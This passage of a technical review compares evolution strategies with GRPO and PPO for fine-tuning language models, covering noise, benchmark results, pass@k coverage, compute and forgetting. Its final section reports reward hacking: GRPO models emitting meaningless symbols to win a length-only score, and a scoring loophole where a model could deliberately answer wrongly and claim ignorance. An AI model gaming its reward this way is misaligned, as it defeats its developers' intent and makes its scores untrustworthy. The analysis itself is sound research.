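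Ba and colleagues count pairing as helpful only when the ratio is below 1. That is stricter than the gradient estimate requires. The estimate divides the difference by 2σ, so any ratio below 2 improves on independent noise. However, shared seeds can also reduce the noise without pairs, through the population mean. The two members of a pair lie on opposite sides of the parent, further apart than two unrelated perturbations usually are, so their answers probably diverge sooner. This fits a matched training run in which pairs improved neither the training reward nor performance on new problems.

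The test used only 16 problems and four directions for new answers at σ = 0.001, and other measurements are more encouraging. Cho and Han compared which GSM8K problems the two members of a pair got right, also at σ = 0.001. The correlation was about 0.37 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.45 for one with 1.5 billion and 0.62 for one with 7 billion. If these figures are typical, sharing prompts helps as much as running 1.6 to 2.6 times as many conversations. The studies' results may differ because of their prompts or the way the models chose tokens. Sharing prompts takes no extra work in a simulation or on a test set, so it makes sense to do it and draw a new batch for the next step.

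Two other remedies are less useful for aggregate outcomes. One is to freeze a set of answers and rescore them with each perturbed model, which gave Ba and colleagues correlations of at least 0.98. But the perturbed models never produce their own responses, so there are no new outcomes, such as complaints or lost time, to measure. The other is greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of token selection but not the narrow fluctuations in accuracy between nearby models. Dailey and colleagues treat those fluctuations as outcome noise in their formulas.

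### When two models cannot face the same conditions

Optimization theorists distinguish two-point feedback, which compares two measurements in each step, from one-point feedback, which uses only one. The simplest one-point estimate is the one-sided form of ES without a baseline. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) notes that the variance of this estimate grows without bound as σ approaches zero. Two-point feedback avoids this problem when there is no noise, because the difference between the two measurements shrinks with σ.

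When scores are noisy, this advantage depends on whether both measurements contain the same noise. *A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) calls the conditions controllable if the experimenter can hold them fixed while changing the parameters. The rates below come from its comparison of published results for smooth convex problems. They leave out constant factors, and e is the remaining distance from the best possible score.

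| Type of feedback | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Two measurements under the same conditions | d / e² |
| Two measurements under independent conditions | d² / e³ |
| One measurement | d² / e³ |

Halving the error takes four times as many steps with shared noise and eight times as many with independent noise. Shared noise allows a tiny σ, which measures the slope at almost exactly the current point. With independent noise, a tiny σ would magnify the noise, so σ has to stay larger and curvature also affects the estimate.

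The speed of two-point feedback therefore doesn't come from taking two measurements. In *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?*, Ye and Chang (2025) prove this for problems without noise. They analyze residual feedback, a method from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that takes one new measurement per step and subtracts the previous step's measurement. For convex functions with a limited slope, it needs on the order of d/e² measurements, the same as the best two-point method. With noise, their general bounds grow with d², but their bound for least-squares problems grows with d. Like the classical bounds, these describe the worst case.

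The slower rates apply to an assistant tested on live users, because two models can't have the same conversation with the same person. The developer can still reduce the noise shared by all the perturbed models by running them at the same time on randomly assigned users. A news event that raises complaints one day then affects every model, and subtracting the mean outcome cancels most of its effect. The remaining noise comes from differences between users, and only more conversations can reduce it.

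Residual feedback is an option when only one version can run at a time, as with a single set of traffic signals. It subtracts the previous score from the current one, which removes the large constant part that makes plain one-point feedback so noisy. The two measurements don't have to be taken under identical conditions, but any change in conditions between them adds noise to the estimate.

### Coarse and rare scores

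Small cohorts cause a further problem when each conversation counts only as a success or a failure. The score can then take only a few values, so different models often tie. A tied antithetic pair contributes nothing to the update. Cho and Han derive an approximate formula for the probability q of a tie:

q ≈ 1 / √(4πM × p(1 − p)(1 − c))

Here p is the success rate and c is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. The formula gives the probability that the two success counts are equal, using a roughly normal distribution for their difference. For a model that answered 47% of problems correctly, with M = 16 and c = 0.42, the formula gives 18.6%, and the measured share of ties was 19.0%. Across 12 combinations of model and cohort size, the average error was two percentage points.

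If all N pairs tie, which happens with probability q^N, the whole step is wasted. Cho and Han define the threshold population as the smallest number of pairs with at least a 95% chance of one that doesn't tie. It was between two and five in all 12 of their combinations. For an assistant with a 1% harm rate and independent conversations, exact probabilities give these thresholds:

| Cohort (M) | Pairs that tie | Threshold, in pairs |
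|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 150 |
| 10 | 83% | 16 |
| 100 | 31% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 2 |

Cohorts of ten conversations therefore make sense only with a large population. Passing the threshold is also far from sufficient. With cohorts of 1,000, 91% of pairs have different harm counts, but most of those differences are due to chance. Cho and Han suggest measuring the share of ties before training, which takes 6,400 responses for 200 pairs with M = 16. This measurement can rule out a population that is too small, but it can't confirm that a population is large enough to learn from.

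In their main experiment, they investigate why MeZO works with one pair while ES on right-or-wrong rewards seems to need about 30 models. They attribute this to z-score normalization. With two pairs, z-scoring turns the two score differences into +1 and −1, so differences of 1 and 2 harms produce the same update as differences of 1 and 50. If both directions reduce harm, z-scoring still makes the less helpful one negative, and the model moves away from it.

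Cho and Han trained three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K and on sorting questions by topic, using two pairs per step. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. With the raw differences, it never collapsed, and it improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-weight model reached about 55% on GSM8K.

The experiment does not show that discarding the size of the differences caused the collapse, because z-scoring also lengthened the steps. Both versions used the same learning rate, and the raw differences were typically about 0.13 for the 1.5-billion-weight model on GSM8K, so z-scoring made the steps roughly five to eight times as long. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. Step length also fits Dailey and colleagues' finding that the average improvement from an update rises with the population size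 N and levels off at about 30. The length of a z-scored step is proportional to 1/√N, so a smaller population makes the steps longer as well as noisier.

Normalization appears to help in larger populations. Ba and colleagues got higher training rewards with z-scores than without them when scoring one model per direction. Part of that gain may come from subtracting the mean, which their unnormalized formula leaves out. For very small populations, Cho and Han propose, but have not tested, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. In the running example, a sensible minimum would be the standard deviation expected from outcome noise alone, so that a population whose scores happen to be nearly identical no longer produces a full-length step.

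## What evolution strategies have achieved on language models

On some reasoning tasks, ES raises a language model's accuracy at least as much as reinforcement learning does. The first study to report an advantage for ES found the largest one, and later comparisons by other groups found a smaller advantage or none. ES also appears to preserve a wider range of correct answers, but no study has yet compared it with reinforcement learning designed to preserve that range.

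### The Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues trained seven open models on Countdown, an arithmetic task. They used the same ES settings for all seven models, and every method generated the same total number of responses.

The version Qiu and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning compares ES with two sets of reinforcement-learning runs. The first set uses two open-source programs, TinyZero for PPO and GRPO-Zero for GRPO. The second uses VERL, a library built for production use, to run GRPO and a variant, Dr. GRPO. Among other changes, Dr. GRPO does not divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

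| Model | Before training | Best of first set | Best with VERL | ES | ES lead over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 3.8 |
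| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 9.9 |

ES did best on every model. Its average lead was 14.4 percentage points over the first set of baselines alone, but 7.0 points once the VERL runs are included, so about half of its apparent advantage came from weak baselines. On the smallest model, for example, GRPO scored at most 0.5% in one program and 13.0% in the other.

More tuning of the baselines might narrow the gap further. For the first set, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model. The KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its original token probabilities. They write that every reinforcement-learning experiment had its own search, but in their appendix they report one only for the first set and describe the VERL runs as using standard settings. The VERL runs are the strongest baselines, so these may have been tuned the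 least.

The training set was also unusually small. It had only 200 problems, so the 3 million responses amounted to about 15,000 attempts per problem. So much repetition could favor whichever method memorizes the training problems more slowly. In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) criticize this setup as non-standard and argue that the practical performance of ES needs further study.

### Mathematics and puzzles

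Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics questions. They compared the trained model with three published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Across five tests, including MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, the ES model scored clearly higher than the original model and in the same range as the other three.

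This comparison favors each side in some ways. The other groups had refined their methods for mathematics, while ES ran in its simplest form. But Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their test scores. This practice, which they note is common in the literature, makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. The PPO model was also trained on a different dataset, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

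Two further experiments began with models that almost always failed. One used ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the model sees a few examples of a transformation and must work out the rule. The model answered by writing a short program that applies the rule to a new grid. After 1,500 steps with a population of 50, Qwen2.5 14B's score on 200 evaluation puzzles rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

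ES can learn from a success rate of 0.2% because it pools many attempts. If each of 50 perturbed models attempted all 200 training puzzles at that rate, they would produce about 20 correct solutions per step. That is enough to distinguish some models from others, and the signal grows as accuracy improves.

The other experiment used Sudoku puzzles on a 4 by 4 grid. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B rose from 2.5% to 69.5% according to the main text, or from 2% to 66.5% according to the appendix. At each of the 2,500 training steps, 32 perturbed models each answered 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million responses. The test puzzles were new, but only 288 completed 4 by 4 grids exist, so most test puzzles probably had the same solution as some training puzzle.

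Qiu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on either puzzle. For ARC-AGI, they cite a report that GRPO brought minimal gains, but that isn't a comparison under equal conditions. The results show that ES can teach a model a task it almost always fails, but they don't establish whether reinforcement learning could do the same.

### Comparisons by other groups

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) independently tested both methods, searching for good settings for each. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks with 200 examples each. The chemistry task tests scientific knowledge, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

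| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

After 300 steps, ES led GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 steps, it trailed by almost seven points on chemistry and led by less than one point on Countdown and BoolQ. The 100-step results matter because ES with 300 steps lost accuracy on earlier tasks when Hoy and colleagues trained one model on all four in turn. The Countdown lead is far smaller than the 16.7 points that Qiu and colleagues found on Qwen2.5 3B. Better tuning of GRPO may explain the gap, though the models also differ.

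The two methods reached similar accuracy, but after Countdown training ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.3 from the original model, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. A random walk explains nearly all of the ES distance. With Hoy and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00075, 100 steps, a population of 30 and 4 billion weights, a random walk's expected distance from its starting point is 0.00075 × √(4 billion × 100/30), or about 87.

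Hoy and colleagues also tested models at several points on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO weights. Accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the two endpoints. This supports the view that ES moves the weights mostly in directions that hardly affect performance on the trained tasks.

Results on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, are less favorable to ES. Sun and colleagues used the standard training and test sets and averaged accuracy over several models:

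| Method | Average accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Plain ES | 75.97% |
| PPO | 77.72% |
| ESSAM, accelerated | 78.02% |
| ESSAM | 78.27% |
| GRPO | 78.34% |

ESSAM combines ES with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose neighbors also score well. At each step, it estimates a standard ES update from a population of perturbed models, then moves the model in the opposite direction, towards lower scores. It scores a second population around this new position, returns to the original weights and applies the update estimated from the second population. This doubles the number of perturbed models per step. The accelerated version uses a smaller first population and runs nearly twice as fast.

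Sun and colleagues argue that plain ES needs this change because it tends to settle on narrow peaks. This is in tension with Lehman and colleagues' finding that ES produced unusually robust networks in a simulated walking task. ESSAM's gain of 2.3 points suggests that the extra step helps on GSM8K, but the gain alone doesn't show that narrow peaks were the problem.

Ba and colleagues found a wider gap between plain ES and GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K for two passes through the data and matched the estimated amount of computation between the two methods.

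| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.3% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% |

ES achieved 37% of GRPO's improvement on the first model and 56% on the second. On the third, it slightly reduced accuracy on the training task. Part of the shortfall may come from the learning rate of 0.00025, half the value that Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown. All else equal, halving the learning rate cuts the average progress per step by about half. But slower progress wouldn't explain why accuracy fell on the third model, which has 7 billion weights.

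Across these studies, ES does best on Countdown, where most models start with low accuracy, and worst on GSM8K, where they already solve most problems. The Countdown studies also used very small training sets, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Three separate groups have confirmed that ES can improve models with billions of weights, but only Hoy and colleagues found that it beat GRPO when judged on a single answer.

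### Does ES keep more correct solutions?

A model can become more accurate on single answers while solving fewer problems over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has higher single-answer accuracy, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first will almost certainly solve every problem, while the second will still solve only 60%. The difference matters in mathematics or programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the correct attempt.

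Pass@k measures this range, called solution coverage. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 32 answers are correct, pass@1 is 6% and pass@16 is 76%. The final score is the average over all problems.

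Reinforcement learning can narrow this range because it reinforces the correct answers that the model samples, which are usually the ones that were already most likely. Rare correct solutions then become rarer. ES instead changes the whole model and does not directly raise the probability of particular responses.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on the original Countdown study. They trained six Qwen models on GSM8K with each method. GRPO was usually ahead when models were allowed one answer per problem, the methods were level at about two answers, and ES led with more. On the three Qwen2.5 models, the untrained model also eventually overtook GRPO as the number of answers grew, but no untrained model overtook ES.

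For harder mathematics, they trained three larger models with ES and compared them with published reinforcement-learning models. The ES models had higher pass@k on all three tests at 7 and 14 billion weights. At 32 billion, the ES model was clearly ahead on Minerva, a set of technical problems, but only competitive on the other two tests.

For each method, they also counted the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved. The reinforcement-learning model in this comparison was trained with Dr. GRPO.

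| Test | Gained by ES | Gained by RL | Lost by ES | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 52 | 24 | 106 |

ES gained 60 problems overall, while reinforcement learning lost 54. In more than a quarter of its losses, the reinforcement-learning model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, whereas ES usually gave a variety of wrong answers.

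Ba and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. The first three rows below show averages over six tasks, including science questions and programming, after training on GSM8K. The last row shows the average over four mathematics tests after training on DeepScaleR, a harder mathematical dataset. The GRPO results in that row come from a previously published model. All figures are percentages.

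| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 GRPO | Pass@1 ES | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 GRPO | Pass@32 ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO had the best pass@1 in every row, and ES had the best pass@32. But the differences in coverage are small, and the table has no error bars. On the 2024 AIME, for example, ES beat GRPO on pass@32 by 70.0% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. GRPO also improved coverage in the last row, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

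Ba and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why perturbing weights could help. Suppose one perturbed model solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. One answer from each gives a 55% chance that at least one is correct, whereas two answers from a single model with the average rate of 30% give 51%. A varied population therefore has better coverage than a uniform one with the same average success rate. But the developer deploys only the model at the center of the population. Ba and colleagues prove that this model gains coverage only if it keeps enough of the population's advantage, which isn't guaranteed.

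A simpler explanation is that ES learned less. In both studies it usually gained less single-answer accuracy than reinforcement learning, so it may have had less opportunity to narrow the model's answers. Hayes and colleagues reply that ES also solved more new problems, which a model that had merely stayed near its starting point would not do. A stronger test would be to stop GRPO when it reached the same single-answer accuracy as ES, then compare their coverage.

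Neither study compares ES with reinforcement learning designed to preserve coverage. Hayes and colleagues list several such methods, including larger allowed updates and a KL penalty that the researcher resets during training. One alternative, Vector Policy Optimization, improves pass@k but lowers pass@1. Orney and colleagues have trained directly for sets of varied, correct answers. The evidence so far favors ES over standard reinforcement learning on coverage, but a developer who wants coverage has other options.

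On DeepScaleR, Ba and colleagues ran ES for half the update budget and then GRPO for the other half. The resulting model had a pass@1 of 52.3%, close to the 52.9% from GRPO alone, and the highest pass@32 of any method, at 79.2%. The same sequence worked badly for Llama 3.2 3B trained on GSM8K, where its pass@32 of 76.5% was lower than that of either method alone.

Coverage is less useful when there is no way to identify the correct answer. One solution is to take the most common answer among many attempts. Hayes and colleagues found that ES overtook reinforcement learning with this kind of voting as the number of attempts grew. Ba and colleagues found that the two methods were within about one point of each other with 32 votes, and that GRPO was slightly ahead on Llama.

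### Tokens, time and memory

Comparisons of ES and reinforcement learning can give a misleading picture because an ES response takes less computation than a GRPO response of the same length. Ba and colleagues estimate the arithmetic for a model with P weights and a response of L tokens:

- **ES:** one forward pass, or 2PL operations.
- **GRPO:** a forward pass, another through a reference copy of the model, and a backward pass, or 8PL in total.

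A 500-token response from a 7-billion-weight model therefore takes about 7 trillion operations with ES and 28 trillion with GRPO. To equalize total compute, Ba and colleagues used 32 responses per problem for ES and eight for GRPO.

An ES run with four times as many tokens may take longer than a GRPO run with the same arithmetic, because generation uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. A model must generate tokens one after another, but a training pass can process all the tokens of a finished response together. The estimate also seems to leave out a pass for GRPO, which typically generates each response and then processes it again for the update. Counting both would raise GRPO's total to about 10PL.

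The next table shows what each comparison held equal and which method had higher accuracy with one answer.

| Comparison | Held equal | ES responses per GRPO response | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | number of responses | 1 | ES |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | estimated arithmetic | 4 | GRPO |
| Hayes and colleagues, GSM8K | number of training steps | 4 per problem | usually GRPO |
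| Sarkar and colleagues, Countdown | hardware and time | more than 1 | ES |

Qiu and colleagues gave ES no more responses than GRPO on Countdown, and therefore only about a quarter of the arithmetic, so extra responses can't explain its success there. On GSM8K, ES didn't beat GRPO even with four times as many responses. The task and the tuning seem to matter more than how the budgets are matched. Hayes and colleagues say they matched computing budgets but don't show the calculation. They used 32 responses for ES and eight for GRPO, which fits Ba and colleagues' rule, but the published models in their mathematics experiments were trained with other groups' recipes.

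There are fewer direct measurements of time, and they depend on the software. EGGROLL and ESMA both did better than GRPO for the time they took, but EGGROLL used a recurrent model and ESMA trained on short trivia answers. Neither result is much evidence about training a standard Transformer to write long answers, where generation takes most of the time.

The memory advantage is clearer. Sun and colleagues report that ESSAM used on average an eighteenth as much memory as PPO and a tenth as much as GRPO. Training an 8-billion-weight model with PPO needed 314 GiB, while the weights alone take up about 15 GiB at 16 bits. These ratios are for training every weight, and the difference would be smaller if GRPO trained only a small adapter.

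The largest model in these comparisons is Qwen2.5 32B, which Hayes and colleagues trained with ES on eight GPUs. Its weights take 64 GB at 16 bits, so each GPU could hold a full copy and score its own perturbed models. MeZO has trained a model with 66 billion weights, but on a supervised loss instead of generated answers. The comparisons come from universities and companies including Cognizant and Huawei, and all used open models. They don't establish how ES would perform on the larger models that frontier laboratories train.

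### What the training scores measured

Nearly all of these experiments score each response separately and train on the average reward. In Ba and colleagues' mathematical tasks, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. Countdown rewards a correct answer and adds a small bonus for the format. ES averages these rewards into one score for each perturbed model, but GRPO can use them separately. The experiments therefore show that ES works as an optimizer, but they don't show that it works on outcomes that can't be split between responses.

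The scores were also much less noisy than a harm rate measured on real conversations. On Countdown, scoring the same model twice on the same problems should give the same number.

Only a few experiments come closer to training on an aggregate outcome, such as ESMA's with paired replies and EGGROLL's with pass@4 and trading profit. Reinforcement learning can also train on these outcomes, and none of them involves thousands of responses to different users. Hayes and Ba both measured pass@k only after training for single-answer accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues leave training directly on pass@k to future work.

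A more informative experiment would use both methods to train on harms per completed task, which has no fixed reward per response, and give each method the same number of conversations. The researchers could then hide which conversations caused the harms and measure how much accuracy each method lost.

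## How training goes wrong and how to notice

An ES run can fail while its training score looks good. The model may lose abilities that the score doesn't cover, or raise the score in a way the developer didn't intend. It may also learn nothing, because normalizing the scores makes the weight updates just as large when the scores contain only noise.

### Loss of earlier abilities

Training on one task can damage a model's performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 200 Countdown problems, once with ES and once with GRPO. Throughout training, they tested the model on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

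ES came close to its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps. Further steps barely improved it, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, which also reached a slightly higher peak on Countdown (56.4% against 53.0%), so the forgetting under ES did not lead to better results on the new task.

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to how far ES moves the weights. After 500 steps, ES had moved them about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost untouched, while ES changed most of them. But the forgetting test covered only one model, one training task and one unrelated benchmark.

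Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ in turn, with 100 ES steps per task. After each task, they tested the model on MMLU, which covers a broad range of general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. The table shows accuracy in percent, along with the predicted and measured distance between the ES-trained model and the original.

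| After training on | Predicted distance | Measured distance | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 0 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.0 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

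General knowledge, as measured by the 14,042 questions in MMLU, declined steadily under ES but not under GRPO. The IFEval results favor ES, but that test has only 541 prompts, so changes of one or two points could be due to chance.

Models trained with ES also lost some of what they had just learned. Averaged over three runs, their Countdown accuracy was 74.5% right after Countdown training and 64.9% after the last task, though the final figure varied widely between runs. With GRPO, accuracy went from 69.2% to 70.5%. The ES models learned more chemistry, however, so the final averages over the four tasks were close, at 74.0% for ES and 75.2% for GRPO. With 300 steps per task instead of 100, the ES models lost much more of their earlier progress.

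The predicted distances come from treating training as a random walk. Each step with normalized scores adds noise with a variance of about α²/N to every weight. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance is

squared drift = α²Td / N

After all four tasks, T is 400, so the squared distance is 0.00075² × 400 × 4.02 billion / 30, or about 30,170. The distance is therefore 173.7. The formula includes nothing about the task or the scores, yet it matches every measurement in the table to within 1%. In separate runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew at 96% of the predicted rate for Qwen and 102% for a Llama model.

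Hoy and colleagues tested whether this movement does damage by moving a model increasing distances along the direction in which ES had changed it, and along random directions. Performance on MMLU and IFEval fell similarly in both cases. This is evidence that drift itself causes forgetting, since moving a model in a random direction can't overfit it to the training problems.

Ba and colleagues dispute that drift is the cause, arguing that the weights can move far without changing what the model can do. In their experiments, ES moved the weights of four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. On the three models trained on GSM8K, ES changed average single-answer accuracy on five unrelated tasks by −0.5 to +1.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With 32 answers per problem, ES raised the average on all three models and GRPO lowered it.

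They also undid every weight change of 0.0015 or less, which removed 78 to 93% of the changes. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable. They conclude that the small share of larger changes produces the improvement and that most of the drift has little effect. Similarly, in ESMA, the largest 10% of changes produced about three quarters of the gain in d′.

This test has two weaknesses. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the 7.5% of changes that remained still accounted for about 41% of the squared drift, and the model was still 26 times as far from the original as the GRPO model was. More importantly, the test measured accuracy on the training task, so it shows that the small changes aren't needed for that task, but forgetting depends on whether they harm other abilities.

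Ba and colleagues also found that many of the largest changes were in normalization layers, and suggested that ES adapts the model through them. Rounding may be a simpler explanation. The largest changes in two of the models were exactly 3/256 and 1/64. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can only store numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 1/256, and numbers between 2 and 4 in steps of 1/64, so larger weights can only change in larger steps.

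Differences in how far the runs moved each weight could explain the studies' conflicting results. The next table ranks the runs by typical change per weight. The figure for Ba and colleagues is an estimate from their published distribution of changes, and the one for Abdi and colleagues is based on an assumed learning rate of 0.0005, the usual value.

| Run | Typical change per weight | Effect on unrelated tests |
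|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.0008 | −0.5 to +1.5 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 0.0014 | −0.5 points on MMLU |
| Hoy and colleagues, two tasks | 0.0019 | −1.3 points on MMLU |
| Abdi and colleagues, 500 steps | 0.0020 | about −10% on HellaSwag |
| Hoy and colleagues, three tasks | 0.0024 | −2.9 points on MMLU |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.0027 | −3.7 points on MMLU |

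The studies' results may therefore fit the same pattern, in which small drift is harmless and larger drift is not. The table can't prove this because the models and tests differ too much, and the longer runs also gave the models more time to overfit.

Ba and colleagues favor overfitting as the explanation, because Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 problems. But GRPO trained on equally small sets in both of the other studies without comparable losses, so a small training set can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could separate the effects of overfitting and drift by running ES with identical settings on 200 problems and on several thousand. Drift doesn't depend on the data, so any difference in forgetting between the runs would come from the data. They could then keep the data fixed and quadruple the population, which halves the drift.

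The simplest remedy is to stop once the target outcome stops improving. In the Countdown run, that would have been after about 200 steps instead of 500. A developer can also halve the learning rate and double the number of steps. If the slope is constant, the model makes the same progress with 29% less drift, but the run needs twice as many evaluations.

Noisy outcomes make the problem worse because they multiply the progress per step by ρ but leave the drift per step unchanged. In the running example with cohorts of 1,000, ρ is 0.30, so at the same settings the model needs about 3.3 times as many steps as it would with exact scores to improve by the same amount. Drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the model drifts about 1.8 times as far. Forgetting may therefore be a greater risk when training on a harm rate than it was in any of these experiments.

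### Gaming the score

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the score leaves out something important. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to give concise answers, scoring only the length of its responses. The penalty was the difference in characters between the model's response and the shortest correct answer to each question. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks.

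Training lasted 1,000 steps and used two questions. The researchers tested each model on eight other simple questions, collecting 20 responses to each. They repeated every setting four times and also measured KL divergence, which increases as the trained model's token probabilities move further from the original's.

| Method | KL penalty | Score | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
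| GRPO | none | 0.867 | 0.86 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | none seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | none seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.27 | none seen |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.81 | none seen |

With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES reached similar scores without a penalty and still gave sensible answers. Their scores also varied much less between runs. The averages exclude runs with reward hacking, so they understate how badly GRPO could go wrong.

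The experiment is small, and neither method came close to perfect conciseness. A score of 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters, so ES's best average of 0.919 is still a difference of about 160 characters. Longer training or a stronger search might have found the nonsense answers too.

Low KL divergence on a few questions doesn't show that the rest of the model's behavior is intact. Hoy and colleagues trained on Countdown and found a lower divergence on that task with ES than with GRPO. But when they next trained on mathematics, the model's chemistry answers typically shifted by 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

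ESMA uses ES to teach a model to judge its own knowledge. The model answers questions and also says Yes or No to whether it knows each answer. ESMA rewards correct answers as well as agreement between the Yes or No and whether the answer was correct. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* warns that if the score rewarded agreement alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying it didn't know. The paper cites as evidence an ablation, a training run without the reward for correct answers.

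The table compares the two scores for the 3-billion-weight model, using its published accuracy and agreement rates.

| Behavior | Points for agreement only | Points for agreement and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Always wrong, always replies No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained model's answers, always replies No | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Trained model | 0.70 | 1.21 |

If the reward counts only agreement, a model that deliberately answers wrongly and then replies No scores far above even the trained model. Adding the correctness point removes the incentive to answer wrongly but leaves a smaller loophole, because a model that always replies No gets exactly one point per question whether or not its answers are correct. That is slightly more than the untrained model earns, so training could have drifted towards always replying No, and the reward would then have stopped protecting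 accuracy. The trained model replied Yes to about half the questions, so this did not happen. Tracking the share of Yes replies would have revealed such a drift early.

**Is a distribution of solutions harder to game?** Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the conciseness result. One is that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, so there are many chances to produce a symbol that happens to earn a high score. The other is that ES averages over perturbed models, which protects only against narrow loopholes that small weight changes would close. Producing a particular meaningless symbol might be a narrow loophole, but replying "No" to everything probably isn't.

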